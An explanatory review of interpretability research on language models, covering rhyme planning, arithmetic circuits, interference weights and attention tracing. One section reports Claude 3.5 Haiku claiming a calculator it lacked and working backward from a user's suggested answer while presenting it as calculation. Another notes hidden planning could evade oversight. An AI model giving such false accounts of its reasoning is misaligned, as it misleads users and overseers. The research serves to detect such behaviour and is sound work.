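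The researchers then suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is moderate evidence of forward planning, given that the models didn't always rhyme even without the intervention.

Steering also changed the earlier words in the second line, but backward planning also requires the new words to make the new rhyme fit better. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and asked the model to finish each one while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so the changes to the earlier words had not made it more likely.

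This is weaker evidence against planning than it may seem. Lindsey and colleagues added a feature for a specific word, such as "rabbit", whereas Hanna and Ameisen added features for a sound. Many unrelated words can share a sound, so a model has less scope to shape a line in preparation for it. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them. Because the two teams used different models and different kinds of transcoder, we can't attribute the contrast with Claude to model size alone.

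A small minority of the couplets had features for a specific later word, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features while the models continued children's stories, the models often wrote the target word. Among the outputs that contained the word and made sense, larger models more often adapted the words before it, as in "had a recurring dream". This looks like planning over a few words, but the effect depended on the steering strength, and few outputs met all the criteria.

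The paper concludes that planning ability grows with size and that forward planning develops first. It also suggests why planning appears late. In ordinary training, a model always sees the correct preceding text, so even if it fails to prepare for a word, the text it is given still leads up to that word. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may benefit more from planning. If so, results from these models may underestimate planning in models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Such planning would matter for safety because a model could pursue a goal without writing down a plan that people could read.

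### Three ways to reach a written answer

Models often write down their steps, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. For example, when someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how it added 36 and 59, it describes carrying the 1, although its graph shows a different method.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which the model had to find a value as one step of a longer solution:

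| Value to find | What the model writes | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{0.64}$ | The correct value, 0.8 | The model finds the square root of 64 |
| $\cos(23423)$ | A value that it says comes from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| $\cos(23423)$, after the user suggests a final answer of 4 | 0.8 | The model divides 4 by 5 |

In the first case, the written step matches the graph. The model represents the square root of 64 as 8 and uses this to write 0.8.

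In the second case, the model had no calculator, so its explanation is false. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making claims without caring whether they are true. The graph suggests that the model guessed, but this is the weakest of the three findings because it relies on the absence of a calculation in the graph, and the CLT may have missed one.

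The model could also have made an informed guess. The cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0. It is above 0.9 or below −0.9 for about 29% of angles, but between −0.1 and 0.1 for only about 6%. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model could have used a pattern like this without it appearing in the graph.

### Working backwards from a hint

In the third case, the user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model will next multiply the cosine by 5, so the cosine has to be 0.8 for the result to be 4. In the graph, features for "4" and "divide by 5" activate a feature for 4/5, which promotes "8" as the next digit. The model thus works backward from the user's answer to get the cosine, but presents it as the result of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

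Suppressing any one group of features ("4", "5" or "divide by 5") moved the model away from 0.8, which supports the path in the graph.

The researchers also changed the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's written reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, the reasoning sometimes included second-guessing, but it always calculated the root correctly and reached the right answer. This test doesn't depend on a transcoder, so it is strong evidence that the hint affects the answer to the cosine problem but not the square-root problem. The graph adds an explanation of how the model uses the hint.

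Checking the written value with a calculator would probably not have revealed the problem. With the angle in radians, $\cos(23423)$ is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so the value the model wrote was nearly correct, but only by coincidence.

The graph doesn't explain why the model relied on the hint. That probably depends on its attention patterns, which the method takes as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) later introduced a way to decompose attention, meant to fill this gap. The examples are also somewhat artificial, and the researchers had a clear idea of what they might find. Unfaithful reasoning would be harder to detect in a long solution if they didn't know where to look.

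### Predicting wrong steps from graph statistics

Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that hold across prompts, so that a program could detect it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which predicts whether a written step is correct. Correctness is different from faithfulness, since a model can follow its stated method and make a mistake, or reach a correct value by copying a hint.

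They trained a transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each step in a solution, the method then works like this:

1. It builds an attribution graph for the step and prunes it.
2. It summarises the graph as a fixed list of numbers. Some describe the whole computation, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about its next token. Others describe the features' activations and influence, or count the active features in each layer. A third group describes how densely the nodes connect and which ones act as hubs.
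3. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

No one has to interpret features for this, so CRV avoids the slow work of labelling graphs. But the classifier has to learn from steps already marked correct or incorrect. Zhao and colleagues generated problems in Boolean logic and arithmetic, where a program could check every step. They also used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A larger language model judged the steps in those, and people reviewed a substantial share of its judgements.

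They compared CRV with ten other methods. Some use only the model's output probabilities, while others use its internal activations without building a graph. The table shows two measures. AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that a method rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50. The false alarm rate is the share of correct steps that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

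| Task | AUROC: best other method | CRV | False alarms, %: best other method | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 58.81 | 75.87 | 88.42 | 79.17 |
| Arithmetic | 76.45 | 92.47 | 63.33 | 37.09 |
| GSM8K | 62.55 | 70.17 | 86.34 | 79.61 |

CRV did best on every task, and by a wide margin on arithmetic. But on GSM8K, the most realistic task, catching nearly all the errors would mean flagging about four fifths of the correct steps. The problem is worse for Boolean logic, where only 0.2% of steps were wrong. In 10,000 steps, CRV would catch 19 of the 20 errors and raise about 7,900 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues say that the method also takes too much computation for routine use, and present it as a research tool.

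The comparison may somewhat overstate CRV's advantage, because only two of the other methods also learned from labelled steps, and neither scored above 57 on any task. Both were probes, small classifiers trained on the model's average activations during a step.

### What the classifier relies on

Zhao and colleagues removed each group of numbers in turn on the arithmetic task to see which mattered most. AUROC fell from 92.47 to 88.31 without the measures of individual features, to 89.62 without the summary of the whole computation (which includes the model's uncertainty), and to 90.89 without the measures of how the nodes connect.

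The graph's connections were therefore the least important group, even though the method is meant to detect errors from the structure of the computation. Much of the useful information seems to be in which layers have active features and how strong those features are. Influence scores require a graph, but activations and layer counts don't. A classifier that used only the transcoder features' activations would be a useful comparison, because it might perform nearly as well with much less computation.

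The signs of an error also differed between tasks. The next table gives the AUROC for classifiers trained on one task and tested on another. The last row is for a classifier trained on all three.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
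| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Transfer was poor, especially between GSM8K and the other tasks. Two of the scores are below 50, so those classifiers did slightly worse than guessing. The poor transfer between arithmetic and GSM8K is particularly discouraging because both involve calculation. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on two of them, but it had already seen examples of each task. These results provide no evidence of a sign of bad reasoning that generalizes to new kinds of problems.

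### Correcting an error

Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct an arithmetic mistake. Asked to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7, when it should have added 7 first, so it got 105 instead of 147.

CRV flagged the faulty step, and the researchers traced the warning to an unusually active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. They returned to the point just before the error and set this feature to zero. The model then added 7 to get 21 and multiplied by 7 to get 147. In another example, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

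These examples show that a classifier's warning can lead researchers to a feature they can use to change the outcome, but they reveal less about what caused the mistake. A feature in the last layer has no later MLPs to act through, so it affects the next token almost directly, and suppressing one that promotes multiplication naturally makes the model less likely to multiply. To learn why the model chose the wrong operation, researchers would have to trace what activated that feature. It would also help to know how often suppressing it spoils steps where multiplying is correct.

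## Arithmetic and the connections that hold on every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but researchers also want to know which connections between features hold on every prompt. Addition is a good place to start because they can test each feature on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18L on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. Haiku got every answer right, and 18L got 98.6% right.

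The researchers plotted the activation of each feature active at the "=" token for every pair of numbers. A feature that responds to a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, because the sum stays the same when one number rises by 1 and the other falls by 1. A feature that responds to last digits appears as a regular grid.

### Adding 36 and 59

In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path finds the last digit of the answer, and others estimate its size with varying precision. The paths use three kinds of features:

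| Kind of feature | Finding the last digit | Estimating the size |
|---|---|---|
| Add features, for one of the numbers | "ends in 6", "ends in 9" | "around 30", "around 59" |
| Lookup features, for a pair of numbers | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | "around 36 plus around 60" |
| Sum features, for the result | "sum ends in 5" | "sum is around 92" |

The lookup features work like entries in a memorised addition table. For example, the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature links those two final digits to a sum ending in 5.

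The two paths give the answer only when combined. Suppose "sum is around 92" narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97. Only one of them, 95, ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include each last digit exactly once, so a rough estimate of the sum is enough. The model never has to carry a 1, although its own explanation describes doing so.

These results agree with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons and described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Arora and colleagues found the same types of features among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how models represent numbers and found directions that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. This suggests that the model does separate calculations and combines the results at the end. Ameisen and colleagues see their features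 as roughly high-precision and low-precision versions of this method. Some features don't fit a periodic description, including one for numbers that start with 95.

### Suppressing a digit

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each supernode as they had in the acronym case. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left "sum is around 92" mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the rough size features for either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. These results support the claim that the two paths work in parallel.

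The safer conclusion from the wrong answers, 98 and 91, is that the last digit depends on the suppressed features and the tens digit does not, since both answers still start with 9. One possible explanation for 98 is that, with the 6 suppressed, the model might have added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8. But then suppressing "ends in 9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, and it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that one should take "such numerology" with a grain of salt. A wrong last digit chosen at random would be an 8 one time in nine, so the first match could easily be a coincidence.

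Suppressing the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5. Suppressing the late "sum ends in 95" feature spread them more widely, perhaps because the model then had to rely on "sum is around 92".

Researchers can better test what a lookup feature means by replacing it with another and predicting the new digit in advance. Anthropic's researchers did this with a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for which the model had to supply the year. The journal published volume 1 in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the same "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature is active. When they replaced it with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as the addition table implies. The experiment also shows that the model uses the feature outside explicit arithmetic problems.

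### Why the model needs lookup features

Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature cannot read both numbers and respond directly to their sum in a single step.

Suppose attention heads have copied information about both numbers to the "=" token. A feature there adds up what it reads, so its value before the activation function is

$$f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c$$

Here $p(a)$ is the contribution of the first number, $q(b)$ is the contribution of the second, and $c$ is a constant. The functions $p$ and $q$ can be anything, but each depends on only one of the numbers. The feature is active if $f$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

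Suppose we want a feature for "sum is 5". It has to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Adding the two values and regrouping the terms gives

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = p(1) + q(4) + p(2) + q(3) + 2c = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If $f(1,4)$ and $f(2,3)$ both exceed $\theta$, their sum exceeds $2\theta$. Since $f(1,3)$ and $f(2,4)$ have the same sum, at least one of them must also exceed $\theta$. The feature is therefore active on 1 + 3, which is 4, or on 2 + 4, which is 6. The same argument works for any four numbers, and Ameisen and colleagues call the result the parallelogram constraint. It assumes that attention and normalisation are the same for all four additions.

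A lookup feature satisfies the constraint. Let $p(a)$ be 1 if the first number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, and let $q(b)$ be 1 if the second ends in 9 and 0 otherwise. With $c = 0$ and a threshold of 1.5, the feature is active only when both conditions hold. If it is active on 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, it is also active on 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which is correct because those sums also end in 5.

A later "sum ends in 5" feature can combine ten such lookup features, one for each pair of last digits whose sum ends in 5: 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 3 + 2, 4 + 1, 5 + 0, 6 + 9, 7 + 8, 8 + 7 and 9 + 6. The original model's neurons also apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs, so the same constraint applies to them. This is a reason to think the intermediate step exists in the original model and isn't just a product of the transcoder.

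### Virtual weights between cross-layer features

Researchers can check whether this circuit works for other numbers by looking at the virtual weights, which are the connections that don't depend on the prompt. A virtual weight multiplies the source's activation when the source's effect stays in the residual stream at one token position.

For cross-layer features, the virtual weight is the edge-weight formula from attribution graphs without the activation and the Jacobian:

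$$V_{st} = \left(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\right) \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ and $e_t$ are again the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector. Suppose a feature in layer 2 writes (1, 0) to layer 2, (0.5, 1) to layer 3 and (0, 2) to layer 4, and a target in layer 4 has the encoder vector (1, 1). The target reads the stream before the layer-4 MLP writes to it, so only the first two vectors reach the target. Their sum is (1.5, 1), and the dot product of that sum with the encoder vector gives a virtual weight of 2.5.

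Ameisen and colleagues calculated these weights for features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts. Their interactive version for 18L includes 2,931 of 10 million features. This reduces the number of possible pairs from about 50 trillion to about 4 million.

Most of the remaining connections made sense and formed a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. Add features promote lookup features, which promote sum features, which promote the answer. For example, the "say a number ending in 5" features receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Many features also promote answers directly. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features promote every number that ends in 5, and rough size features promote every number in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

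*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies the same idea to vision transformers. The goal is to read circuits of visual concepts directly from a cross-layer transcoder's weights, because calculating attributions over a large dataset takes a lot of computation.

### Large connections that are never used

The addition circuit was readable partly because the researchers had chosen a narrow task and removed every feature rarely used in it. When they looked at a feature's connections to the whole dictionary, they found them much harder to understand. For a "say a game name" feature in 18L, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

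The cause seems to be superposition. In the earlier example, five features are represented as arrows in a plane. If the next layer only has to copy each feature, the ideal weight is 1 from each feature to its own copy and 0 to the other copies. The actual virtual weights are the inner products of the arrows, so each feature also has useless weights of 0.31 to the copies of its two neighbours and −0.81 to the copies of the other two.

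Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random seed, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This supports the idea that interference weights are mostly accidents of how a network arranges its features.

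Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. In a second toy model, with a more complicated circuit and 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary but think interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits across all inputs. Avoiding it was their main reason for studying individual prompts with attribution graphs.

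Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in 18L by sampling 1,000 features from their addition graphs and checking all of those features' connections over about 150 million tokens. If two features were never active together, they counted the connection as unused. Most small weights were unused, and so was a significant share of the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile. This doesn't prove that the unused connections are interference, because the sample may have missed the rare texts that use them. The test also doesn't work for negative weights, because a strong negative weight may be the reason two features are never active together.

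It is unclear whether researchers can safely ignore interference weights. These weights are part of the model and can affect its output on unusual inputs. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than the useful weights do, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

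### Correcting for features that occur together

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the source's average direct contribution to the target, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] V_{st}$$

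Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 when it isn't. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

For example, suppose a "say a game name" feature is active on four of 1,000 tokens, with activations of 1, 1, 4 and 4. The table shows five invented features that connect to it.

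| Source feature | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | At 2, on the target's two strong tokens | 0.004 | 1.6 |
| Competitions | 1 | At 2, on the target's two weak tokens | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Tax forms | 5 | Never with the target | 0 | 0 |
| English text | 0.1 | At 20, on all four tokens | 0.008 | 2.0 |
| "Say a player's name" | −5 | Only when it switches the target off | 0 | 0 |

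Both measures remove the large but unused weight from "tax forms". TWERA also ranks "chess" above "competitions", which ERA rates equally.

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the real game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. Sorting this way removed many unrelated connections but kept the most understandable ones, including those with another "say a game name" feature and a feature for ultimate frisbee. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, global weights also connected a general feature for harmful requests to features for specific kinds of harm.

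The last two rows of the table show what can go wrong. "English text" has a tiny virtual weight but the highest ERA and TWERA, because it is very active whenever the target is. Ameisen and colleagues found in practice that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. The correction therefore removes interference but also changes which of the other connections look important. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA depends on the dataset used to measure co-activation, which limits it as a weight-based method.

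"Say a player's name" has the opposite problem. It suppresses the target so effectively that the two are never active together, and it therefore gets the same score as the irrelevant "tax forms". This could hide important circuits, such as the one that suppresses "can't answer" features, which attribution graphs can also miss.

ERA and TWERA also cover only connections within one token position. Researchers could calculate a virtual weight through each attention head, but they would still need to know when that head attends to the source position. Some connections also pass through several heads.

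### Interference in a tiny language model

A more direct way to identify interference is to remove a connection and see whether the model gets better or worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The model has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact. The researchers replaced its MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder and added the reconstruction errors back separately.

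They then wrote out every virtual weight between the model's tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that pass through attention heads and those that determine where the heads attend. There were about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of original parameters.

One of these weights is clearly interference. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

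Turner and colleagues use two measures to find such weights. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much a weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of a token with probability $p$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p\,(1 - p)\right]$$

Suppose a source is active on 1% of tokens, with an activation of 1. A weight of 2 to a token that then has a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.0042. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.0000008. The second weight is twice as large, but it has almost no effect because other parts of the model already make the token very unlikely. The effectiveness of the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

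Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight, so a negative value means the weight is harmful. Removing the weight of 2 raises the loss by 1.70 when the token it promotes is correct and lowers the loss by 0.30 when that token is wrong, so the weight is helpful if the token is correct more than 15% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and telling which effect is larger takes a lot of data. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness for all the weights on about 537 million tokens, but could measure helpfulness for only a sample of the weights, mostly on a billion tokens.

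Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list and moved "E" up to second place, behind "T". For a feature that responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, sorting moved unrelated Arabic-script tokens down the list, although some harmful weights remained near the top. A feature for Chinese text didn't need sorting because its largest weights were already on the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

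Effectiveness can also reveal inhibition, because for connections to features it compares the target's activation with and without the weight. For example, one feature is active on line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but these are misleading because another input, through attention, mostly cancels them. The most effective weights are negative and come from spaces and other whitespace tokens. The feature needs more input from attention to activate on those tokens, so it stays mostly inactive there and responds to line breaks.

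### How much of the model is interference

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured its loss on new text. The original loss was 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random.

| Weights removed | Weights remaining | Increase in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
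| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most of the weights therefore hardly matter, and removing the least effective ones worked far better than removing the smallest. But even with 85% of its weights removed, the expanded model had about 17 times as many weights as the original model had parameters. It performed much worse when only 1% of its weights remained, which made it roughly the size of the original.

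A better measure probably wouldn't reduce the number much further. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of these values may be noise, but the clearly positive share alone amounts to tens of millions of weights across the model. However, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness. That would still be about 8 million weights, and removing all the others at once could have effects that wouldn't show up in tests on single weights.

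They suspect the problem is their choice of units. The same computation might need far fewer connections if the units were, for example, groups of tokens such as languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens. They haven't tested this. Their transcoder also had several polysemantic features that a better one might separate.

The experiment is strong evidence that interference weights exist in a trained language model, because the case of "IN" and "utions" doesn't depend on a transcoder. The methods will be hard to apply to larger models. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of possible pairs, over a million times the number of weights in the tiny model. Turner and colleagues expect researchers to need measures that take less computation, such as improved versions of ERA and TWERA. In the tiny model, a modified version of expected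 attribution gave results quite similar to effectiveness, but to detect inhibition it used the same comparison with and without the weight, which the original ERA lacks.

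## Computation in attention

Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they show what information the attention heads moved between tokens, but not why the heads attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts, because the main part of the computation for those prompts is deciding where to attend.

### What frozen patterns leave out

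Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. We can see from these edges that the model says "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why it chose "Sally" over other earlier words, such as "visiting" or "loved". The model must have picked out the word that followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph doesn't represent how it found that match.

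Researchers call this behavior induction and had already explained it in small attention-only models. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that the previous token was "Aunt". A later head, the induction head, attends to a position where the recorded previous token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method might be seen as a step backward in this case.

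In a second example, the model is asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" and to the token "B" itself, so it shows that the model copied the letter but not how it recognised 1945 as the right answer. The researchers found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers guessed that the last token attends to whichever option has such a feature and copies its letter, but they couldn't test this with their graphs.

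### Attention scores as pairs of features

One remedy is to trace each attention score back to features. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to key position $k$ from query position $q$ is

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of the two streams when the other is fixed. Suppose we have an SAE that writes each stream as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, scaled by their activations $a_i$, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the product gives

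$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^{(q)}\, a_j^{(k)} \left(d_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Each term in the double sum pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature. The expression in brackets depends only on the head's weights and the two features' directions, so it is the same on every prompt.

This invented example shows the score from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", with two active features at each position and no bias or error. Activations are in brackets.

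| Feature on the second "Aunt" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | "First name" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 2 × 2 × −0.25 = −1 |
| "A name comes next" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The score is 6 − 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 8.5, and most of it comes from the match between "Aunt" and "name of an aunt or uncle".

However, the attention a position gets also depends on the scores of all the other positions, because the softmax normalizes across them. Suppose the text also mentions Peter, who is nobody's uncle, so only "first name" is active there. Peter's score is −1 + 2 = 1, and if these were the only two positions, "Sally" would get 99.9% of the attention. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, "Sally" would also score 1, and each name would get half. To explain why a head attended to one token, researchers may therefore also have to explain why it gave little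 attention to others.

The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of active features. For a single head and a single pair of positions, 100 active features on each side, plus a bias and an error, give the score 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms, and 200 features on each side give it 40,804. One way to shorten the list is to add up each row and column of the table. In the example, "Aunt" contributes 5 in total and "a name comes next" contributes 3.5. With 100 features on each side, this leaves 204 totals to read, but they no longer show which features matched.

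### Assigning an edge to particular heads

Researchers had already traced attention to features. For example, Ge and colleagues reported individual SAE features that form a crucial part of an attention score in GPT-2 small. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a systematic way to find which heads' scores are worth explaining.

An edge in an ordinary attribution graph can combine billions of paths through different sequences of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between features in adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses a single layer, so it can involve several heads in parallel but never a chain of them. The part of the edge that goes through attention is

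$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) A_h(p_s, p_t)$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their decoder vectors, $O_h V_h$ is the head's OV matrix, and $A_h(p_s, p_t)$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. Each term is one head's contribution, which the researchers call its head loading.

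For instance, suppose the activations are 2 and 3. A head with a bracketed expression of 0.8 and attention of 0.5 has a loading of 2.4. A second head with a bracketed expression of 1.6 transfers the feature twice as strongly, but if its attention is only 0.01, its loading is about 0.1. Researchers would examine the first head's query-key pairs and ignore the second head.

Because the method uses SAEs, it loses one of the main advantages of transcoders, that features affect one another linearly through the MLPs. Kamath and colleagues also tried two methods that add features for attention outputs, but errors accumulated from layer to layer in both, and error nodes came to dominate the graphs.

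### How the model finds "Sally"

In the Aunt Sally example, a small set of heads accounts for most of the connection from "Sally" to "say Sally". Their attention scores seem to combine two rules, one that matches any name and another that specifically matches the names of aunts and uncles.

The researchers also traced how the model marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. Many edges connect "Aunt" features on the first "Aunt" to features on "Sally" that represent the previous token, and nearly all the strong ones go through the same few heads. These heads' attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on "Sally" matching features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". This broadly fits the earlier account of induction, but the heads match kinds of words as well as exact tokens.

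To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the match causes the model to copy the name, because the intervention changed where the heads attended but not the information available for copying.

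With a longer name, the model makes two matches at once. When a prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" features match features for the token after "Mary", and "name of an aunt or uncle" features match each other. The researchers saw no strong contributions from the mixed pairs, so the two matches separately increase attention to the same word. They call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, since several other pairs also contribute.

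Their analysis leaves out the effect of position. If a text introduces several people with titles, each name should attend to the title just before it, but the feature pairs they found don't explain how it would do so. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the matrix in the bilinear form changes with the distance between the tokens.

### How the model picks "B"

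The results for the multiple-choice question support the guess about "correct answer" features. The heads that carry the letter to the last token tend to attend to tokens with these features. Part of this tendency comes from the query-side bias and is present in any context, but the tendency is stronger when the text requires a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C.

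The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of World War II, together with features for the end of the war on the question's tokens. Error nodes hide how this information moves between tokens, so it is still not clear how the model recognises the right answer.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a later study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. The explanation again involves attention, with "harm detection" features on the key side interacting with "refusal" features on the query side to lower the correct answer's attention scores. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, but a consistent effect across a dataset is stronger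 evidence than an effect on one prompt.

### Heads that check an answer

Attention heads sometimes do more than determine what to copy. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out the banana's color and compares it with the stated one. The features that led to the two answers received their input from similar features on "banana", so an ordinary graph wouldn't explain why the answers differ.

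Two sets of heads carried the information. Those the researchers call concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. The match between yellow and banana raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while red does the opposite. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the answer changed to "No".

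The same heads behaved similarly when the model had to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A feature for numbers 5 apart matched the 5, and the researchers again saw no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum. These heads may therefore check many kinds of statements, though two examples are too few to tell how general they are.

### Replacing attention with sparse heads

Analyzing one head at a time works badly if a single operation is spread across several heads. Researchers call this spread attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a constructed example in which two heads implement five operations, and an earlier attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90% of them.

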